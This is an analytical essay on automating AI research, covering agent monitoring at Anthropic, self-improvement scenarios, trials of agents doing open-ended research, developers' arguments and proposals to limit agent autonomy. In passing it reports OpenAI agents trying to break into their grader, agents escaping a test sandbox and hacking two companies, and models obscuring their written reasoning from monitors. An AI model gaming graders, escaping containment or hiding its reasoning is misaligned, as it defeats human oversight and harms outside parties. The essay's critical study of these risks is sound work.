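Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds of the total was at the collaborating level. Anthropic found no work at AL5. It based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

The 26 per cent is consistent with the 80 per cent of code, because Claude can write nearly every line of a program while an engineer closely directs it, and that work would count as AL3. The leading share is the better guide to autonomy because it depends on how much direction a person gave, but it also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and how well a chat log records who did the thinking. It also doesn't show whether the supervisor checked the work before it took effect. In the invoice example, an agent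 that prepares the whole week's payments from one instruction would be leading whether or not the manager had to release them.

Anthropic's other disclosures show that people don't watch most of what its agents do. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. According to Mint, a second system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Employees also look at the results of the tasks they assign.

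### Three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes where this might lead. In its first scenario the trend stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data don't produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's systems would still spread through the economy and change it. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve.

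In the second scenario, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading here. It expects the gains to compound, with companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, but it also expects the slowest part of the process to limit the overall speed, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If agents did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would finish ten times as fast, and faster agents couldn't improve on that. A company that wants more speed therefore has a reason to take people out of the remaining tenth, whatever it currently says about their role.

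The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement. The pace would depend on computing power and any efficiencies the systems discovered, and people would mostly oversee and verify. Anthropic is least certain here about whether the systems would stay aligned with what people intend. The systems might find better ways to ensure this than people have, or the rare failures of current models might grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the company's piece, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. Clark sees internal evidence that outsiders don't, but his company also gains when people believe him. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found in Anthropic's piece "some marketing,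 and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

An obvious objection is that choosing the problems matters most, and people still do that. Anthropic replies that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Anthropic says Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. This is a reasonable argument for faster progress, but AI would also need the judgment to choose good problems before it could run the whole research loop.

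### An outside test of open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton that includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, tested that judgment directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

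The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal existed.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this before the trial, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

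The failures came from decisions about what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, whose comments covered many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never changed their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a dependable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. They can't tell whether these reviewers were dependable, though, because the reviewers may simply have rejected everything.

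The evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. Both developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

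Their result doesn't refute OpenAI's claim to have an intern, since the intern's tasks are well defined and these weren't. It matters more for the 2028 researcher, if that system is to choose its own questions. It also helps explain why Anthropic's safety experiment went so well, because the agents there could see from a score at every stage whether they were getting closer. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the work on leading models is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score. If Anthropic is right that most of it is raising a known score, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal.

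### Whether the loop sustains itself

Faster research doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers at several universities and at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show why it might not. They ask whether progress could accelerate through AI improving AI alone, with no growth in staff or computing power. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and if the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' ability, progress slows even if AI does all the research.

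In their model, the answer depends on multiplying three quantities:

- The return to research is how much more efficient AI training becomes, in percentage terms, for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1 per cent gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points.
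- The response of research to capability is how much one additional index point raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they solve for the value at which the loop would sustain itself.

The loop accelerates if the product is greater than 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, that requires one more index point to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

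To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI tools. Anthropic's researchers later reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, each point of progress would lead to a little under 0.6 of a further point, and progress would fade unless the company kept adding people or computing power.

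Both the 9 per cent estimate and the 15 per cent threshold are uncertain. The fourfold figure behind the estimate is the median guess in a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. A twofold gain would give only about 4 per cent per point. For the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual gain across the whole process of building a model. Using that figure in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, halves the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate what the newest models add. The calculation is good evidence against being certain that the loop has started or that it can't start soon.

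Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. In that case, automating AI research might do little to advance developers' other aims, such as Meta's household agent or Amodei's virtual biologist. A shortage of computing power could also stop this narrow acceleration, because even a very capable research agent needs computing power to run experiments. By one estimate, experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

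Better data from the companies would settle some of this. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes public information on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how research spending is split between capital and staff, and whether people's ability to oversee the work keeps up with its speed. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast training efficiency is improving inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for how much of any laboratory's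 research budget goes on running them.

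## What reasons do the developers give, and do they hold up?

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that automating AI research could go badly, but are continuing with it. Their leaders give five main reasons, mostly in essays by Amodei, Altman and Pachocki. A sixth motive, revenue, gets much less space in the essays than in the companies' accounts. Most of these arguments concern whether to build capable AI, and even a good argument for building it can leave open whether it should act without a person's approval.

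### The benefits, and the cost of waiting

The most familiar argument is that developers should not delay, because AI will bring large gains in medicine, science and income, and people die or stay poor while they wait for them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument on 30 November, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing science, medicine, business and cyber defence.

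The size of the gains is a forecast, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. Even if the forecast is right, the gains lost to delay have to be weighed against the added safety, as Amodei himself does. He wants to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. So the benefits are a reason to build AI eventually and to avoid pointless delay, but neither company's leaders treat them as decisive.

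In medicine, too, the benefit of AI depends much more on its capability than on its autonomy. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system. Suppose that finding a candidate takes three years today, and that an AI system could do it in three months unattended, or in six months if scientists approved each round of experiments. Testing and approval would take seven years in either case. The supervised system would bring the drug to patients two and a half years sooner than today, and the unattended one would save three more months.

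The case for unattended research would be stronger if trials became much shorter, or if thousands of projects were waiting for the same few scientists. Amodei expects AI to produce more candidate treatments than the present system can handle, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept control groups with fewer recruited patients and computer simulation in place of some animal tests. Those reforms would strengthen the case by making laboratory time a larger share of total development time. For now, though, they would probably save patients more time than removing the scientists' approval would.

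### Rivals, and whether a pause is feasible

Another argument starts from the number of companies and countries able to build powerful AI:

1. If a careful developer, or a democratic country, stops, the others will carry on.
2. It would be worse for a careless company or an authoritarian state to get there first.
3. So the careful ones should keep going.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of its founders, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, makes the practical case for the first premise. They called stopping the development of superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the rewards are so large, the cost of building it falls each year and the number of builders is growing. Stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, they wrote, and even that might not work. In a later statement about its nonprofit structure, OpenAI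 said it also wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI".

Amodei puts most weight on the second premise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay he published on 30 November, then called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He attached three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. (If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he adds, it would stop.)

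All three reasons concern whether a pause is desirable, and they could hold even if a pause were feasible. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the disagreement is only about getting China and the other developers to join. If he wouldn't, the danger from rivals isn't his deciding reason, and his argument rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence, or for why Anthropic would notice in time if it were misplaced.

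The main reply to Amodei on feasibility comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) accepts much of the worry about China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in the United States alone couldn't be enough. But unlike Amodei, he concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He thinks American companies should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

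A pause of this kind is a bargaining move, so it could still make sense even though one country can't hold it for ever. If the talks fail, the country loses the part of its lead used up during them. Losing a few months is much less serious than falling three years behind, which is the case Amodei illustrates with the Marines. However, a month could matter much more if AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei thinks it has been since the summer. Lifland would need the talks to succeed or fail quickly, and nobody knows whether they would. Amodei welcomes the steps that the White House has taken with China towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Those steps are some evidence that the two governments can talk about AI, but not much evidence either way on whether China would accept a limit.

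OpenAI's own proposals also make a pause look less impossible than the 2023 statement suggests. In the same document, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested limiting frontier progress to an agreed yearly rate and creating an international inspectorate to track computing power and energy use. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when needed. Inspectors who could tell whether a country was exceeding an agreed rate could probably also tell whether it was training large models at all. Governments might be less willing to agree to a pause than to a yearly limit, but a pause doesn't look harder to verify.

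The argument from rivals has a more general weakness, which is that every competitor can use it. An American company can point to China, a Chinese company can point to the United States, and each gives the other a reason to continue. In *An Alien Mind*, a September essay, Pachocki (2026) says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He adds that he isn't saying greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for the research community to do collectively. Both statements can be true, and together they explain why one company keeps going and give the companies a good reason to stop competing on speed.

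### Using AI researchers to make AI safe

The argument most specific to the automated AI researcher is that developers need it to make AI safe. Nobody knows how to make systems much more capable than today's reliably act as people intend, and researchers are unlikely to find out without help from AI. Altman and Pachocki write that to make enough progress on alignment "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us".

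Pachocki's argument for this is partly theoretical. To trust a model in a situation unlike its training, researchers would need a theory of how it carries over what it has learned, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also cites two past advances that were closely tied to progress in AI generally. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers as a training signal. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

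His history supports a narrower claim than the one he needs, because human researchers devised both methods and needed stronger AI only as something worth studying. Amodei makes this point when he says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of those models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. That is a good reason to have capable models in the laboratory, but researchers can learn a great deal from a model without letting it choose experiments. The better evidence that AI can work as a colleague is Anthropic's trial in which Claude agents beat two human researchers, though on a safety problem that people had chosen and scored.

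Relying on AI systems to do safety research can also be circular. Suppose one reports that a new training method makes the next model honest. Unless people can check the result, they have to trust the system that reported it, and the research was supposed to establish whether such systems can be trusted. A system with the wrong aims might report a false result on purpose, but it could also just favour the answer its training rewarded. Pachocki warns that a model trained hard enough on very difficult objectives can learn to bend thoughts that seem aligned so that they serve the goal. Amodei describes OpenAI agents that tried in July to break into the system grading them. An AI researcher with either habit would be least reliable when scoring its own safety work.

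The developers' answer, to go in small steps, is reasonable. People use a system they can still monitor to help align a slightly stronger one. Once they have good evidence about the stronger system, they use it to help align the next. Nobody has to trust an untested system, but every step depends on the monitoring still working at that level.

Pachocki reports that the monitoring is getting weaker. OpenAI has avoided training on its models' written reasoning, so that they would have no direct incentive to hide anything in it, but its evaluations show that it can rely on that reasoning less and less. One cause he gives is that the models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. He hopes to improve monitoring,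 partly by training monitors that read a network's internal activity directly. But by 22 November, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expected existing methods of checking alignment to degrade further. He also thought AI's help with alignment and monitoring was unlikely to be fast enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

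Lifland is even more doubtful. He calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous" and doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

The circularity therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it limits what the argument can justify. AI can do safety work that people can check, such as finding faults, running experiments with clear scores and proposing methods for others to test. The argument is weakest for judging whether a new system is safe enough to build on, because that judgment is hard to check and a mistake in it affects every later step. An AI researcher can also make models more capable as well as safer, and nothing in the argument ensures that a company will use it mainly for safety. Pachocki himself concludes that AI-assisted safety work should be combined with a coordinated slowdown.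 He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### The "Race to the Top"

Anthropic justifies its place among the leaders by its influence on other AI companies. Amodei argues that these companies compete for staff, customers and reputation, so when a prominent one adopts a safety practice and does well, its rivals come under pressure to copy it. In his view, a careful company at the front therefore makes the whole field safer than it would otherwise be. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

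In his November essay, Amodei describes one way Anthropic influences its rivals. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

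Outsiders can check the case of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. The mechanism seems to have spread the promise, but Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

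Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but he concedes the largest objection to it, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and he points to occasions on which it gave up revenue or part of its lead. Whether he is right depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Mowshowitz is harsher. He thinks Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice, and that what Anthropic counts as the top is still badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission, in a footnote, that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If a close second has nearly as much influence as the leader, the safety argument gives little reason to be first.

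Leading by example also works poorly for practices that a company won't adopt alone. Amodei's September plan made slowing down depend on coordination across the industry, with government support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the document that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares, Mowshowitz concluded that admitting evaluators was the only step the company would take alone to pace itself. Anthropic has since taken some small steps by itself, which a later section examines. The Race to the Top is more convincing for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research, than for slowing down, which Amodei now considers necessary.

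### Extending people or replacing them

Altman and Pachocki say OpenAI's AI should make people better able to pursue their own aims, and should leave it to them to judge which aims are important. Altman's April principles promise people "more capability and agency". The argument is that people have goals they lack the time or skill to reach, and that AI makes them more powerful by supplying both. On 30 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman made human empowerment both the reason to continue developing AI and the basis for limiting it.

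Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where pumps and appliances reduced the work of hauling water and washing clothes by hand. The people who had hauled the water got both the pump and the free time. By contrast, when an employer buys an AI agent to process invoices, the employer can do more, but whether the clerk can too depends on what the employer does next.

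Suppose two firms, each with five clerks, buy the same agent. One keeps all five and has them renegotiate contracts and chase discounts that nobody had time for before. The other keeps one clerk to read the log and dismisses the rest. Both firms have the same software and the same slogan from the supplier, so neither can show whether the agent extends what workers do or replaces them. To tell the difference, an observer would need to know whether the people who used to do the work still have jobs a year later, whether their pay and hours have held up, and whether they can still refuse or change what the agent does, since a person can keep a job but lose all the decisions in it.

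For this reason, some of what developers report is hard to classify. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work. The researchers probably get help faster. The colleagues who used to help them may have more time for their own research or a less important role, but it's unclear from the report which.

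Amodei is more pessimistic about jobs than Altman and Pachocki. He thinks there is a decent chance of significant, lasting job loss whatever Anthropic does to steer its customers away from cutting staff, and that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He wants governments to track displacement because they hold data that the companies don't. If he is right, a developer can sincerely intend its AI to extend what workers can do and still sell systems that replace them.

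### Revenue from agents

The essays mention commercial pressure mostly as something that makes safety harder, and contain less about how much the companies earn by selling AI that works. The table below shows the latest quarterly figures from *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT that draws on American press coverage.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
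|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96bn | about $10bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $567m | $10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Sales through cloud partners | Included in revenue | Only OpenAI's own share of some sales |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. Anthropic's revenue would be smaller if it counted cloud sales as OpenAI does, so its real lead is probably narrower than $7 billion. Anthropic disclosed its own results while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company can be sued for misstatements. OpenAI's results come from a presentation to investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on an unnamed person, while Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, cites documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. Jin appears to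 have calculated OpenAI's loss from its adjusted margin, since 109 per cent of $10 billion is $10.9 billion. "Adjusted" figures leave out some costs, so the full loss could be larger.

OpenAI also told investors in September that its annual revenue was running at about $50 billion. Four quarters like the third would bring in only $40 billion. Projecting a strong recent month over a whole year would explain the difference, but the September figure would then be a forecast that the growth will last.

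None of these totals separates agents from chat. OpenAI's includes subscriptions from about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers and some advertising. But both companies are clearly relying on agents' work. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), Anthropic overtook OpenAI this year partly because of its coding tool. In October, OpenAI released a cheaper model for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing and data entry.

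How Anthropic charges matters more here than the totals. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* quotes the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which was filed on 26 October and which Mowshowitz reviewed, as saying that charges based on use are expected to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue". Anthropic therefore earns money from an agent for as long as it runs, but nothing while the agent waits overnight for someone's approval. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports from the filing that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending roughly $900 by September. The same article cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Anthropic needs its customers to use much more AI to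 meet commitments of that size.

The incentive has limits. Customers may leave if an unattended agent pays the wrong supplier, and some, like ExxonMobil, restrict agents for their own reasons. Supervised agents also use a lot of computing power. Both companies have also accepted commercial costs for safety. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September. But these decisions only slowed development, and neither shows that the company would give up revenue to keep a person approving what its agents do.

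In the filing, Anthropic also lists operating "with a high degree of autonomy" among the conditions in which AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Companies list risks very broadly in share filings, so this warning isn't an admission. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the same document, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

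A financial motive doesn't make the other arguments false, since Amodei could be right about medicine and also gain from being believed. But it gives outsiders a reason to check which decisions the revenue explains better than the essays' arguments do.

### Which arguments support letting AI act alone?

Most of the case for drug discovery still holds if scientists approve each round of experiments. The argument about rivals mostly holds under supervision too, because a country can lead in AI while its people approve the important actions. The exception is work where waiting for a person means losing. Pachocki says the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is defence against other AI, including protection "against rogue agents in real time". At its August rate, Anthropic's internal filter screens over 370 agent decisions every second, too many for any team of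 people to approve one by one. But the filter only allows or blocks, and a wrongly blocked action can usually be tried again. Defence therefore justifies giving some systems a narrow power to act alone, but it is a poor argument for agents that run a business. Amodei accepts fully autonomous weapons as a legitimate defence against foreign adversaries, but he wants even those to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers.

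Competition is the strongest reason any of the developers has for removing people from the process, because a company that drops human review can outpace one that keeps it. Zuckerberg's exception for AI that improves itself rests on the fear of falling behind. But the developers' own warnings are gravest about this kind of AI, and a limit shared by all the companies would weaken the argument, because no company would then fall behind by keeping its reviewers.

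The safety argument supports AI that works beside researchers, something like levels 2 and 3 on the user-role scale, where a person can still question the work. It counts against level 5 once people can no longer check the results. The Race to the Top is neutral, because a leading company would put pressure on its rivals to follow whether it required human approval for every payment or training run or sold unattended agents. Altman and Pachocki's claim about extending people counts against unattended agents wherever people would lose decisions they want to keep.

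That leaves the economic argument, which the essays describe in terms of growth and the accounts in terms of use. Letting an agent pay invoices unattended saves a firm money mainly because it no longer needs a clerk to check them. Those savings are real, and customers may share them through lower prices. They are the best ordinary reason to want an autonomous AI worker. But the money saved is the clerk's wage, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that AI will extend people and not replace them.

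## Who asks developers to stop short, and where would each draw the line?

The people who ask developers to stop short mostly accept that AI could speed up medicine and raise incomes, but they doubt that it has to act alone or become far more capable than people to do so. Some want no one ever to build a particular kind of agent, and others want a pause until researchers know more. The largest group of laboratory staff has asked only for the means to slow down.

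### The Hugging Face researchers

The call that bears most directly on AI workers came from four researchers at Hugging Face: Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. They published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* in February 2025 and revised it that October. They rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls:

| Type of agent | What the model controls | What people control |
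|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | The whole program |
| Router | Which path the program follows | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

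They want nobody to build the last type, which their introduction defines as a system that writes and executes its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They fear that an agent with complete freedom to do so could override human control.

They support the ban with a comparison across 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy, equity and safety. They collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, identified recurring benefits and harms, and considered how each would change as agents gained autonomy. They did not measure these effects, so the comparison is an organised set of judgments.

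They mark risk as rising with autonomy for nine of the values. An agent that arranges somebody's life, for example, needs access to calendars and contacts, so a breach exposes more. Steps that are harmless one at a time can combine into something dangerous, and an agent that uses ordinary screens as a person does could delete files or spend money without triggering an alarm. For the other five values, autonomy can bring more benefit as well as more risk. A more independent agent may finish more tasks, but somebody may have to untangle a chain of its mistakes.

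"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance. Its closing example is a 1980 false alarm in the United States, when computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another. The example supports human judgment, but it depended on a second source of information, which a person approving an invoice lacks if they see only the agent's own summary.

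The ban has no end date and covers AGI. OpenAI's older definition of AGI includes autonomy, but the Hugging Face researchers argue that any AGI that is developed should not be fully autonomous, because people should always keep some control. They ask for reliable override systems and ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, but they don't say who would enforce the ban. Mitchell doesn't see her position as opposed to innovation. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she said that innovation is really needed in guardrails, security and privacy.

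### From rising risk to a ban

A risk that rises with autonomy doesn't by itself show where to stop. If every step up adds some risk and some benefit, a cautious person could stop at the router and a bolder one could go to the top. Stopping just short of the top makes sense only if the last step adds much more risk than the earlier ones or very little benefit.

The Hugging Face researchers have a good argument for the jump. With the first four types, developers choose the code an agent can use, so they can block it from, say, communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a route they never considered. But developers can also limit what such an agent can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes sandboxing, which restricts a system's ability to affect the world, for instance by stopping it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files.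 A coding agent in a sealed test computer can write new programs without affecting anything outside, as long as the seal holds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment in July, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. That incident is better evidence for the researchers' position than anything they had in 2025.

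The claim about benefits has held up less well. Even in 2025 it fit poorly with their view that autonomy could also help with five of the values. They may have meant that the last step, to full autonomy, adds nothing useful to what a multi-step agent can do, but they never compare those two types directly. Since then, agents that write and run their own code have become a large part of how AI companies work. The Claude agents that beat two human researchers on a safety problem designed and ran every experiment themselves, which is a clear benefit if such agents count as fully autonomous.

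It is unclear whether developers already break the ban on fully autonomous agents. By the table's description, "creates and executes new code", every ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous, including the ones that write most of Anthropic's code, and developers would be breaking the ban thousands of times a day. If "beyond predefined constraints" is also part of the definition, an agent in a sandbox is not fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents*, the compendium from September 2026, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which would mean nobody has broken the ban.

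Neither reading covers the invoice agent if it pays suppliers and settles disputes unattended, using a fixed set of functions that its developer wrote. On the Hugging Face scale this is a multi-step agent, one type below the banned one, even if nobody reads its log for a year. An agent that writes code for an engineer who checks every line may be at the top of the scale. The scale ranks agents by their control over the program, whereas the user-role scale of Feng and colleagues ranks them by what is left for a person to do. Anyone worried about AI workers that act without approval needs a line based on the person's role.

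A line of that kind would have to deal with cases where waiting for a person is dangerous. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2026 working paper, gives the example of driverless taxis. Passengers can't specify every action on the way, and the car must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents without consulting anyone. The Hugging Face ban wouldn't affect a car that doesn't write its own code, but a general rule that people approve every consequential action would prohibit it. A workable ceiling would therefore need exceptions for driving, as it would for cyber defence.

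*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes approval requirements that vary by action and by agent instead of a fixed line. Because nobody can approve every action in a long chain, people should decide at set points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable, so autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This safeguard condition applies to one agent at a time. It suits the invoice business better than a ban, because it would keep a person approving bank transfers for longer than drafts. But it sets no upper limit, so an agent with a good enough record could earn the right to do everything alone. The record may also mislead, since an agent that has paid 50,000 ordinary invoices correctly may never have handled a forged one.

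### What semi-autonomous systems do to the supervisor

Two of the four Hugging Face researchers have since made an argument that makes their own alternative look harder to carry out. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practised and informed its operator becomes, and the less ready to step in when it fails.

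Users of AI agents have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time, and its constant requests for permission encourage the rubber-stamping that Feng and colleagues worry about. Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that even experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that because companies commonly train models on people's responses, careless approvals could reinforce poor work.

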